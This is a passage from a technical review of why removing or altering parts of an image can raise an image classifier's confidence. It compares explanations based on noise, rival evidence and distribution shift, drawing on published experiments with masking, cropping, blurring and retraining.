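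The adjustment pixels complicate this account. Adding them lowers the confidence from 0.757 to 0.6, but when given only these pixels, the network still correctly outputs washbasin. They therefore don't look like noise or like evidence for a toilet seat.

The result also shows that evidence from different pixels doesn't simply add up, unless the network favors some classes even on a blank image. If each set of pixels added a fixed amount to each class's logit, and a blank image gave all classes equal logits, the adjustment pixels would have to add more to the washbasin's logit than to any other, because "washbasin" is the answer they produce alone. Returning them to the image would then widen the washbasin's lead over every other class and raise its confidence, but its confidence falls. The shape of the masked area changes too, and a network may respond to that outline.

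Selection also partly explains the rise from 0.6 to 0.757. In their main experiments, Kelly and Chockler require the complete pixels to score at least as high as the whole image, so the program continues until they do. Such a set always exists, since the whole image qualifies, but in the washbasin example a much smaller set scores well above the whole image.

Their ladybug example shows how fragile these small sets can be. A ResNet-50 recognises a ladybug from the sufficient pixels alone, but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changes its answer to "eft", a young newt. Given the whole image, it answers "ladybug" again. Kelly and Chockler give the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another, either of which is less than 0.05% of a 224 × 224 image. So few pixels can hardly depict a newt. The network was probably close to a tie between several classes, as its confidence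 of 0.04 for the washbasin's sufficient pixels suggests, and almost any change could have altered its answer. The example does not show that the added pixels were noise in the full photograph.

A photograph that MobileNet misclassifies as an ox fits the rival-evidence explanation a little better. The complete pixels raise the confidence in "ox" only from 0.292 to 0.298, and MobileNet classifies the rest of the image as a moped. However, it classifies the adjustment pixels as a picket fence. More often, removing the complete pixels changes the prediction to a similar class. For example, when the muzzle of a colobus monkey is masked, the network classifies the image as a guenon, another monkey. Much of a typical photograph therefore supports both the predicted class and similar classes, so removing a region can remove evidence for both a class and its strongest rival.

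### Whether backgrounds help or hurt

Backgrounds are the most likely source of rival evidence in most photographs, and researchers have tested them on far more images. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained only on the backgrounds classified about 40% to 50% of normal images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds as a whole are not noise.

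Xiao and colleagues tested how much networks depend on backgrounds by pasting each object onto the background of another photograph, either from the same class or from a randomly chosen class. The table shows the range of accuracies for five networks trained on ImageNet.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 91.0% to 96.8% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 69.7% to 85.4% |
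| Object on a background from a random class | 56.1% to 77.6% |

Replacing a photograph's original background with another from the same class lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 points. Using a background from a random class instead lowered it by a further 6 to 14 points, a smaller drop than the first in every network. Some of the first drop may come from losing details of the original scene, and some from rough edges and other effects of cutting and pasting.

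Xiao and colleagues also compared a network's answers on individual photographs for the full image, the background alone and the object on a random background. About 35% of images needed their own background for a correct answer, and few were misclassified because of it. Deliberately chosen backgrounds caused many more mistakes. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found a background that made the network give the background's class instead. So a background can be strong evidence for the wrong class, but the original background usually supports the right answer.

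Newer networks show much the same pattern. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on both images and text. Replacing the natural background with a plain or random fill lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. When they instead erased the objects and filled the gaps with generated scenery, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, choosing from 1,000 classes.

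When the models misclassified these empty scenes, they named one of the 25 classes most similar to the missing object about a quarter of the time, compared with 2.9% expected by chance. A background thus tends to support a group of related classes rather than a single one. A dog's background, for example, may help rule out sofas and ships but also support other breeds. Removing it raises confidence in the predicted breed if its support for other breeds outweighs its help in ruling out unrelated classes. The average loss of accuracy suggests that the help is usually larger.

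This experiment also gives some evidence about frequency. Bersch and colleagues placed each object on black, on white and on 1/f noise, a random pattern in which coarse variations are stronger than fine ones, as in natural photographs. Only the noise contains fine detail away from the object's outline. If meaningless background detail were a major source of confusion, accuracy should have been clearly higher on the plain backgrounds, but it varied little. This counts against the noise explanation but doesn't settle the question, because the networks may be less affected by this artificial pattern than by real grass or fabric.

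Bersch and colleagues then moved the objects into scenes from increasingly dissimilar classes. Accuracy fell steadily in all 35 models, by about 9 to 19 points between the most similar and most dissimilar scenes. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for the visibility of its pasted edges. Against some backgrounds, however, dissimilar objects were easier to recognise. These backgrounds were more often human environments, while natural scenes caused most of the interference.

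Measurements inside one vision transformer showed the object and the background supporting competing classes. The network divides an image into small patches, and its internal values show which class each patch supports. In some of its mistakes, many patches supported the object's class but the final answer was a different class. The correct class was still among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. Removing the background should help the correct class most in such cases, because the network has already detected the object and the wrong class leads only narrowly.

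### Cropping and zooming

Cropping removes the background without adding a black area or an outline inside the picture. It usually also enlarges the object, which changes its frequencies. If the object doubles in size, stripes that repeated every 3 pixels repeat every 6. A gain in confidence after cropping may therefore come from the larger object rather than the missing background.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, made 324 versions of each image, using 36 sizes and nine positions. The highest-scoring network, a vision transformer, classified at least one version correctly for 98.91% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 82.59% using ordinary crops. Even AlexNet, a network from 2012, improved from 56% to 90% on the original ImageNet labels.

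These figures count an image as correct if any version of it gets the correct label, so they depend on knowing that label, as the label-guided JPEG selector did. Taesiri and colleagues compare them with 32.4% for 324 random guesses, but a network's errors are rarely random. When Inception V3 misclassified an unaltered ImageNet image, the true class was in its top five about 72% of the time, so a small change could often bring it to the top. As with the JPEG selector, a fair control would use versions that keep the content being tested, which here is the background.

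Applying the same zoom to every image is a better test. Enlarging the centre raised accuracy for all five ImageNet-trained networks but not for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. CLIP did best at a scale that left enough background around the object. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the centre zoom raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. But ImageNet-A includes only images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so almost any alteration would have improved its score.

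Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, cropped images to the object. A separate program proposed boxes and scored how likely each was to contain an object. They multiplied this score by the classifier's confidence and used the box with the highest product. This method favours boxes that give high confidence, but it doesn't use the correct label, so accuracy won't necessarily rise. They tested ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP2, a newer model trained on images and text.

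| Test images | ConvNeXt, full image | ConvNeXt, crop | SigLIP2, full image | SigLIP2, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 77.2% |
| Hard ImageNet (background closely tied to class) | 81.3% | 76.4% | 74.4% | 57.3% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| ObjectNet (unusual settings and angles) | 25.7% | 39.3% | 60.7% | 59.4% |
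| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 60.9% | 64.6% |

Context helps when the setting is typical of the class, and it matters most when the object itself is hard to identify. For fungi, whose surroundings are a clue to the species, cropping lowered the accuracy of BioCLIP, a model for biological images, from 18.6% to 13.6%. Context hurts when the setting is rare for the class or contains other prominent objects. SigLIP2 gained much less from cropping than ConvNeXt, even on the collections with misleading backgrounds. Some of SigLIP2's losses on Hard ImageNet came from badly placed crop boxes rather than missing context.

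Cropping to the centre of the image gave ConvNeXt 37.5% accuracy on ObjectNet, nearly as much as cropping to the object, so most of the object crop's gain may come from better framing. On ImageNet-A, the centre crop reached only 13.8%, compared with 30.0% for the object crop, so finding the object and excluding its surroundings clearly mattered on that dataset.

Janouskova and colleagues also combined the two views, using the prediction from the crop when its weighted confidence was higher and the prediction from the full image otherwise. This raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on ImageNet to 83.4%, slightly above either view alone, and kept most of the gains on the difficult collections. Combining two predictions often helps anyway, but the result is more consistent with a mixture of useful and misleading backgrounds than with backgrounds that are mostly noise.

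In two of their examples, where CLIP chooses from a short list of labels, context helps in one and hurts in the other. The model correctly classifies a full photograph as a car with 80% confidence, but classifies the cropped object as a plug. In another photograph, it classifies an apple as a tennis ball with 89% confidence, then as an apple with 99% confidence once the background is removed. Although the background was strong evidence against "apple", removing it lowers the confidence in "tennis ball", the class predicted on the intact image. For removal to raise confidence in the predicted class, the background must support a rival class too weakly for that rival to win. Accuracy figures miss such cases.

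## How distribution shift could raise confidence

Removing part of an image can make it unlike the network's training data, and the network's confidence on such an image need not reflect the evidence that remains. Distribution shift could therefore raise confidence whatever the removed part contained. The other two explanations require that part to have contained either noise or evidence for a rival class.

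In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal point out that every way of removing evidence also introduces new evidence. If an experimenter paints part of a picture plain green, the network may treat the green as grass and assign more probability to classes often seen on grass, such as giraffes. When they trained a program to draw masks, they therefore varied the fill at random so that the program couldn't learn to exploit any one fill. Half the time they used a strong blur, and otherwise they used a random colour with random noise added.

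But new evidence can favour any class, so anyone who attributes the rise in confidence to distribution shift also has to explain why that evidence would favour the predicted class.

### Fills that favour certain classes

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured which classes a network predicts more often when parts of an image are missing. They blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. With a random half of the squares blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter blacked out, the network's new predictions mostly bore little relation to its original ones. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

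The results were similar when they filled the squares with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel, so the bias is not limited to black squares. Scattered squares of any colour look rather like a crossword, so their arrangement probably matters too. The bias was weaker with very large squares, which are more like the single black surround in the dog example.

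Vision transformers can process an image with parts missing, whereas a convolutional network needs pixel values in the gaps. A transformer turns each square of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could delete the tokens for the removed squares. For a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing, while ViT-S, a small transformer, predicted flatworm or sea slug. ViT-S also showed much less bias than ResNet-50 when the researchers blacked out the squares instead of deleting the tokens.

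If missingness bias caused most of the rises in confidence, they should be less common in transformers. Grad-CAM's masks did raise confidence much less often with ViT-B than with ResNet-50. But they also lowered ViT-B's confidence far more on average than ResNet-50's, so they may just have removed more of the image content it relied on.

The bias usually works against the predicted class. A push towards "maze" raises confidence only in photographs the network already classifies as mazes, and lowers it in all the others. Some fills favour more ordinary classes. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 often mistook prairie grouse for black grouse when they blacked out the bird. The same fill should make the network more confident about a real black grouse. Such rises would cluster in classes that resemble the fill.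 In Cai's convolutional networks, real heat maps raised confidence on more than a quarter of ImageNet images, which is too many for a few favoured classes to explain.

With only a few classes, a biased fill could raise confidence much more often. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out patches of brain scans and found that a vision transformer's answers shifted towards "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible. Suppose a black fill adds 1 to the "healthy" logit of a two-class network. Every "healthy" prediction then becomes more confident, although the fill adds no information about the patient. A "healthy" prediction with a confidence of 0.70, for example, rises to 0.86. A "tumour" prediction with the same confidence falls to 0.46, which reverses the network's answer.

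Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias without changing the network. They trained a linear formula to correct the logits from masked images to match the network's answers on the intact images. Since a linear correction works, the fill seems to shift the logits in a fairly regular way. The correction often worked better than modifying the transformer to ignore the masked patches, so deleting tokens may not remove the bias as completely as the ImageNet results suggest.

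### Outlines that reveal the object

A mask that follows an object exactly hides the object's pixels but leaves its silhouette. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether networks use that silhouette. They took photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, covered the object in each with a plain colour, and measured how often the network still gave the right class. Then they cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask has the same area and colour, but its outline no longer matches the object's.

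For sunglasses and obelisks, with a black or grey fill, accuracy differed little between the whole mask and the broken one, although it should be much higher with the broken mask, which usually uncovers part of the object. For T-shirts, the network could even do better with the whole shirt covered than with pieces of the mask elsewhere. Colour probably contributes, since many sunglasses are black and many obelisks are grey, and a mask in the object's own colour is close to a drawing of it.

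Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much a mask can give away. They used heat maps to choose the most important pixels in CIFAR-10 images, then trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, with no image content. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also split the information that an altered image carries about its class into three terms:

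I(image; class) = I(image; class | mask) + I(mask; class) − I(mask; class | image)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal once the mask is known. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask would add once the altered image is known. When the fill is a fixed colour, a network can easily work out which pixels are missing, so the third term is close to zero and everything the mask reveals counts as if it came from the remaining pixels.

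The 80% figure is a rough upper limit, because that network was trained on masks and an ordinary classifier may ignore most of the information in them. The masks also came from a network's own heat maps, so they may have encoded its answers as well as the objects' shapes. Still, researchers continue to treat the leak as a problem. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a test with ROAD, which Rong and colleagues designed to reduce the leak. ROAD fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each of the four nearest and 1/12 for each diagonal one), plus a little noise, which makes the mask's outline much harder to detect.

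Balasubramanian and Feizi's remedy for convolutional networks, layer masking, avoids showing the network a fill at all:

1. Before each convolution or pooling layer, set the masked positions to zero. Then extend the kept region outwards by about the width of the layer's filter, giving each new position the average of its filled neighbours.
2. Run the layer as usual.
3. Make a new mask for the output. A position counts as kept if any of the inputs it depends on was kept.
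4. Repeat for every such layer. At the end, where the network averages each grid over the whole image, average over the kept positions only.

The extension in step 1 prevents a sudden drop to zero at the border, which would activate the network's edge detectors. The table shows accuracy averaged over all levels of removal, from none of the image to all of it, for squares of 16 × 16 pixels.

| Network | Method | Random squares first | Most important squares first |
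|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| ResNet-50 | Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| ResNet-50 | Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |
| EfficientNet | Black | 0.252 | 0.424 |
| EfficientNet | Grey | 0.661 | 0.580 |
| EfficientNet | Layer masking | 0.561 | 0.459 |

With a plain fill, ResNet-50 lost more accuracy when random squares were removed than when the most important ones were. If the lost content were the main problem, removing the important squares should have hurt more. Important squares tend to lie together, while random ones are scattered like the black squares in a crossword, and this pattern seems to have done more harm than the loss of the object. With layer masking, removing the important squares reduced accuracy more, as expected.

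EfficientNet's training had included grey patches. The model was far more accurate on images with grey squares than on images with black ones, although both remove the same content. Whether a model has seen a fill in training can therefore matter a great deal, but in these tests an unfamiliar fill lowered accuracy.

The mask's outline can push the classifier toward a particular class, which the fill's colour usually doesn't. When a mask keeps the object and blacks out everything else, the border traces the object, so the silhouette and the content support the same class. But this rarely makes up for the lost background. Accuracy still fell when Bersch and colleagues used plain backgrounds, even though these give a clean silhouette. The dog's mask also kept only about 5% of the pixels, so its outline was probably not dog-shaped.

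### Evidence that blur and grey leave behind

Filling in a region may also fail to remove the evidence there. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) covered the bird in each of 1,000 photographs in four ways and counted how often an Inception-v3 still classified the species correctly.

| Fill in the shape of the bird | Photographs classified correctly |
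|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blur keeps the bird's broad shapes and colours, which were enough for about a quarter of the photographs. Agarwal and Nguyen also blurred 2,000 whole ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. After blurring, the network's average confidence in the original class was still 0.32, whereas an even split among the classes would give 0.001.

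Grey, by contrast, erases every pixel of the bird, so the 13.3% must come from the outline and the surroundings. The generated backgrounds hide most of the outline, so their 8.9% is a rough estimate of what the surroundings contribute, which leaves about 4 points for the outline. Random noise also leaves the outline visible but scored lowest, so the noise itself must have disrupted the network.

The evidence that remains after part of an image is removed explains why confidence doesn't collapse. It cannot explain why confidence rises, because losing some of the evidence for a class adds no new support for that class. Confidence could rise if blur removed more evidence for a rival class than for the predicted class, but the loss of rival evidence or noise would then explain the rise without distribution shift.

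### High confidence far from the training data

A network may also be confident because an image is unusual. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this happens in networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. When every pixel value in almost any image is multiplied by a number α, the network's confidence in some class approaches 1 as α grows, provided that no two classes' logits depend on the pixels in exactly the same way.

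The proof follows the image along a ray, the straight line that it traces as α increases:

1. Among images that switch on the same set of ReLUs, each logit is just a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of all possible images into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
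3. From then on, the logit of class k is α × sₖ + aₖ, where sₖ is the slope for that class and aₖ is a constant.
4. The probability of class k is then

pₖ = 1 / (1 + sum over other classes j of exp(α(sⱼ − sₖ) + aⱼ − aₖ))

If class k has the largest slope, sⱼ − sₖ is negative for every other class j. Each exponential therefore shrinks towards zero as α grows, and pₖ approaches 1.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't apply directly to photographs, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. They multiplied images of random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, which took a median multiplier of 8.1. After they clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. Valid images can therefore produce extreme confidence too, but these images are very strange, with about 88% of pixel values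 at the maximum when the multiplier is 8.1.

Unlike multiplying a photograph by 8, blacking out part of it keeps the image within the normal range, because ordinary photographs also contain black pixels. The theorem gives high confidence to the class with the steepest slope along the ray, which may not be the class predicted for the original photograph. It doesn't cover vision transformers, because their attention layers multiply parts of the input together, so the networks aren't linear within regions. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later showed how to prevent the problem in ReLU networks by adding an extra class that takes most of the probability far from the training data.

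In a more modest version of the same idea, an alteration multiplies all the logits by the same factor, greater than 1. This widens the gaps between them, so the leading class always gains probability. With the logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0 from the earlier example, a factor of 1.5 raises the first class's probability from 0.57 to 0.66, although the relative evidence is unchanged. Distribution shift could therefore raise confidence in the predicted class across many kinds of image if it makes logits larger.

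Distribution shift usually weakens the signals inside a network. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compared familiar and unfamiliar inputs across eight datasets. The less familiar the inputs, the closer the outputs came to a constant, the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier, this prediction is the share of each class in the training set. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's bias terms, which don't depend on the input, increasingly determined the output.

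ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so this drift pulls every confidence towards 0.001. It could raise confidence only where one class dominates the training set. For example, if 90% of a network's training scans were healthy, its confidence in "healthy" would drift towards 0.9 on unfamiliar scans.

Hein and colleagues also found lower confidence on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on new CIFAR-10 images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. The last two figures are still far too high for images that belong to none of the ten classes. Cai's random masks fit this pattern too, since they make images unfamiliar without favouring any class and seldom raised confidence.

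In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a ResNet-50 classified a freight car with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.391, and greying out patches of the background, with the car still present, lowered it to 0.003. Losing useful background may explain some of the second fall, but a more realistic generated background lowered the probability less, so the unnatural grey fill seems to have contributed.

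Kang and colleagues note that adversarial inputs are an important exception to the drift. Hein and colleagues found the same when a program adjusted their noise images to maximise confidence, which raised their average confidence from 0.825 to 1.000. Searching for a mask that gives high confidence is similar, though the program has less freedom because it can only hide pixels. The typical effect of distribution shift is therefore good evidence about masks that nobody optimised, but weak evidence about the masks from EXP-CAM or Opti-CAM.

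Even when confidence on a masked image is high, it may not mean what it usually does. A network is calibrated if, for instance, it is right on 53% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.53. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that common classifiers are badly calibrated on the altered images that explanation methods use. They also proved that the measured value of keeping part of an image, meaning how much it reduces the network's average loss compared with removing everything, equals

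bias of the fully masked image + information in the output about the class − calibration error

Only the middle term concerns evidence, so changing the fill can alter the measured value without changing what the kept part of the image reveals. To reduce the error, Decker and colleagues divide the logits by a number that depends on how much of the image is missing. Researchers who study rises in confidence could apply the same correction first. If a rise disappears after the correction, it came from the scale of the logits, because dividing them all by one number doesn't change their order.

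### Small alterations and large rises

Defenders of the noise explanation can reply that much of this evidence concerns heavy masking, whereas mild blur or compression barely moves an image away from the training data. Balasubramanian and Feizi say that blur and added noise have the advantage of "not changing the input distribution drastically". Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs support this, since blurring the bird scored 0.94 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while greying it out scored 0.73. Jain and colleagues also found less missingness bias with blur than with plain colours, though blur didn't eliminate it.

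The reply works for gentle filtering but not for the most striking examples. Confidence for the brambling rose at a JPEG quality of 10, far below that of most ImageNet photographs. Adversarial examples also show that an image can look almost unchanged to a person and still be very different for a network.

Larger rises in confidence are also harder to explain. Slight changes that weren't chosen for their effect tend to produce slight rises, as Fake-CAM's blanked corner did. Large rises mostly come from heavy masking or from searching for changes that raise confidence, and distribution shift is hardest to rule out in those cases.

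### What should happen when the fill changes

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter keeps the mask and changes only the fill.

| Cause of the rise | A different plain colour | Blur | A fill that blends into the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fill's colour favours the class | The rise disappears or moves to other classes | It mostly disappears | It mostly disappears |
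| The outline reveals the object | The rise remains while the outline is visible | It shrinks as the outline softens | It mostly disappears |
| The unfamiliar image enlarges the logits | The rise changes with the fill's familiarity | It usually shrinks | It usually shrinks |
| The removal took away high-frequency noise | The rise remains | It remains | It remains |
| The removal took away coarse rival evidence | The rise remains | It shrinks, because blur keeps coarse content | It remains |

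The table has no row for evidence that remains after a region is filled, because that evidence cannot raise confidence. It can make the comparison harder to interpret, however, since a blurred region may still support the predicted class and keep confidence high.

Testing black, white and grey fills isn't enough, because the outline of the filled area could raise confidence with all three. The most informative comparison is between blur and a blended fill. If confidence rises with both, lost fine detail is a good candidate for the cause. If it rises only with the blended fill, the removed part probably contained coarse features that supported another class. A generated fill would blend in most naturally, but it can add new objects or restore the ones the mask removed.

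Jain and colleagues ran a version of the colour test with LIME, a method that hides many random combinations of patches and estimates how much each patch contributes to the predicted class's logit. They repeated it with eight fill colours and compared the lists of most important patches. With ResNet-50, the lists for different colours agreed hardly more than random lists would. They measured importance, not rises in confidence, but a patch's estimated effect on the predicted class evidently depended heavily on the fill colour. With small patches and a convolutional network, a rise in confidence measured with a single fill is therefore very weak evidence about what the patch contained.

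## Experiments that separate noise from distribution shift

Testing several fills shows whether a rise in confidence depends on what replaces the removed region, but all such fills are rare in an ordinary network's training data. Experimenters can reduce this mismatch by training a network on the altered images, using a fill that resembles a real photograph, or making the network skip the removed region. Most experiments with these methods measured accuracy or drops in confidence, so their results apply only indirectly to rises.

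### Removing content and retraining

A retraining control has three steps:

1. Remove the same kind of content from every training and test image.
2. Take a network trained on intact images and test it on the altered test images.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images and test it on the same altered test images.

Both networks lose the removed content, but the altered images are unfamiliar only to the ordinary network, because the new one was trained on images with parts removed. The gap between their scores therefore roughly measures distribution shift. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) used this design, known as remove-and-retrain, to compare explanation methods in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They found that a sparse subset of pixels is enough for high accuracy on popular datasets.

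Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested classifiers, with and without retraining, on images with most pixels removed at random. They kept 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, or 10% in each ImageNet image, and set the rest to zero.

| Network and dataset | Intact images | Random pixels, ordinary network | Random pixels, retrained network | Share of the fall that retraining recovers |
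|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 10.1% | 51.3% | 48% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2% | 0.8% | 64.5% | 83% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 0.3% | 55.7% | 73% |

On ImageNet, most of the collapse came from the network's unfamiliarity with sparse images rather than lost information. How much each cause contributed is only a rough estimate, since a retrained network can also learn tricks that work only on sparse images.

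This design could also reveal whether the removed content is noise that networks overweight. If it is, a network trained without it should beat the ordinary network's score on intact images. Random pixel removal is too crude for this test because it also removes most of the useful content.

### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Carter and colleagues used a search program to choose which pixels to keep. It starts with the whole image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers confidence in the predicted class the least, until every pixel is masked. The last 5% to be masked, about 51 of 1,024 pixels, form the subset. People recognised only 19% of a sample of these subsets, compared with about 94% of intact CIFAR-10 images.

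Networks trained on intact images classified the subsets about as accurately as whole images, and with more confidence. Over all 10,000 test images, average confidence in the predicted class rose by 0.035 for ResNet20, 0.016 for ResNet18 and 0.012 for VGG16. Confidence had little room to rise, since ResNet18 was already at least 99% confident on 8,596 of the intact images.

Losing high-frequency noise is unlikely to explain the rise in confidence. A single bright pixel on a flat background contains every frequency in equal strength, while coarse patterns dominate an ordinary photograph. Fine detail therefore makes up a much larger share of the masked image than of the original. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network is highly confident in a class based on parts of an image that people find meaningless.

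Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the effect either. The logits of two ResNets were rescaled so that confidence matched accuracy better on intact images. For images that still reached 99% confidence, the networks needed only 2.9% and 3.5% of the pixels to reach it. But this correction may not hold for masked images.

Other networks misclassified most of the subsets. ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8%. ResNet20 and VGG16 reached 29.2% and 27.5%. If the masks had mainly removed something that confuses networks in general, the other networks should have done better. But images this sparse are unfamiliar to every ordinary network, so a second network could fail on them even if the mask had removed real noise. This check works better with masks that remove less of the image.

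Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on the pixel subsets. The new networks reached 92% to 95% accuracy on the corresponding test subsets, compared with 50% to 54% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. The researchers conclude that the chosen pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold across the dataset. Their results with mixed pairs of networks may complicate this conclusion.

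| Network that chose the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | Accuracy of other networks trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | ResNet18 92.5%, VGG16 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | ResNet20 94.9%, VGG16 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | ResNet20 92.1%, ResNet18 92.6% |

A ResNet20 scores 92.5% when trained and tested on whole images, but 94.9% when trained and tested on only the 5% of pixels selected using ResNet18. A twentieth of an image is unlikely to contain more information about the object than the whole, so the selection itself probably reveals ResNet18's prediction. The search keeps pixels that support the class ResNet18 predicted, and a new network can learn to recover that prediction, even when it is wrong. The same pattern appears on corrupted test images, where ResNet20 scores 69.4% on whole images and 75.1% on ResNet18's subsets, almost exactly ResNet18's own score.

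Carter and colleagues based the search on the predicted class so that the true label couldn't leak into the test subsets, but the prediction still leaks into them. Checking whether the new networks repeat the errors of the network that chose the pixels would show how much they depend on this leak. Random subsets don't leak the prediction, so the accuracy of about 50% on them is the safer estimate of how much 5% of the pixels reveal about the class.

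The ImageNet results also suggest that a search favouring the predicted class discards evidence for other classes, including the correct one. Inception v3's top answer was right for 77.2% of whole images and 73.9% of its own 10% subsets, a small loss. But when its top answer was wrong, the true class was still in its top five for 72% of whole images and only 37% of the subsets.

Sparse images might disturb the lower ranks just because they are unfamiliar, but networks retrained on such images showed a similar difference. The retrained Inception v3 had higher top-1 accuracy with chosen pixels than with random ones (71.4% compared with 64.5%), but lower top-5 accuracy (83.7% compared with 85.4%). Losing the evidence for rival classes would produce this pattern, although the leaked prediction could contribute to it.

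### Low-pass training on CIFAR-10

Simple filtering can produce a large mismatch without a search. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) first reported the CIFAR-10 result mentioned earlier, in which low-pass training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only about 3 points. They also tested an ordinary network on the filtered images. These are their results for a DenseNet-121, with the first accuracy inferred from the 3-point drop.

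| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | About 93% |
| Unfiltered | Low-pass | 27.45% |
| Low-pass | Unfiltered | 89.67% |
| Unfiltered, then a few more rounds on low-pass | Unfiltered | 90.79% |

The ordinary network lost about 65 points when the images were filtered. The low-pass network lost only a little, which suggests that nearly all of the ordinary network's drop came from distribution shift. The drop is therefore very weak evidence that the removed detail was useful. But the low-pass network still did slightly worse than the ordinary network did on unfiltered images, and it should have done better if filtering had removed overweighted noise.

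*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* gives more direct evidence that the fine detail is informative. It reports that a network trained on both low-pass and high-pass images classified 57.3% of the high-pass test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The high-pass images kept only the finest 16 × 16 coefficients.

The thesis also reports that ignoring fine detail can help a network classify some corrupted images. Low-pass training lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.4% to 91.1%, but raised its average accuracy on corrupted images from 72.5% to 79.8%. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 57.6% on images with added random noise, but fell from 88.0% to 81.2% on images with fog. These results match those of Yin and colleagues for networks trained with a low-pass filter. According to the thesis, even the benefit on corrupted images may be specific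 to CIFAR-10.

The warning is based on a measurement by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change within each frequency band that would alter a network's answer. They called the size of that change the margin. A large margin means the network hardly responds to that band. Margins were similar across the spectrum on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. When the researchers trained new networks on images with the high and low frequencies swapped, the ImageNet pattern largely reversed, so it depends on the data and not only on the network's design.

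If ImageNet networks respond weakly to the finest detail, removing it can do less to raise their confidence. Yin and colleagues' stripe test seemed to show a strong response to this detail, but it is hard to compare with a search through whole frequency bands for the smallest harmful change.

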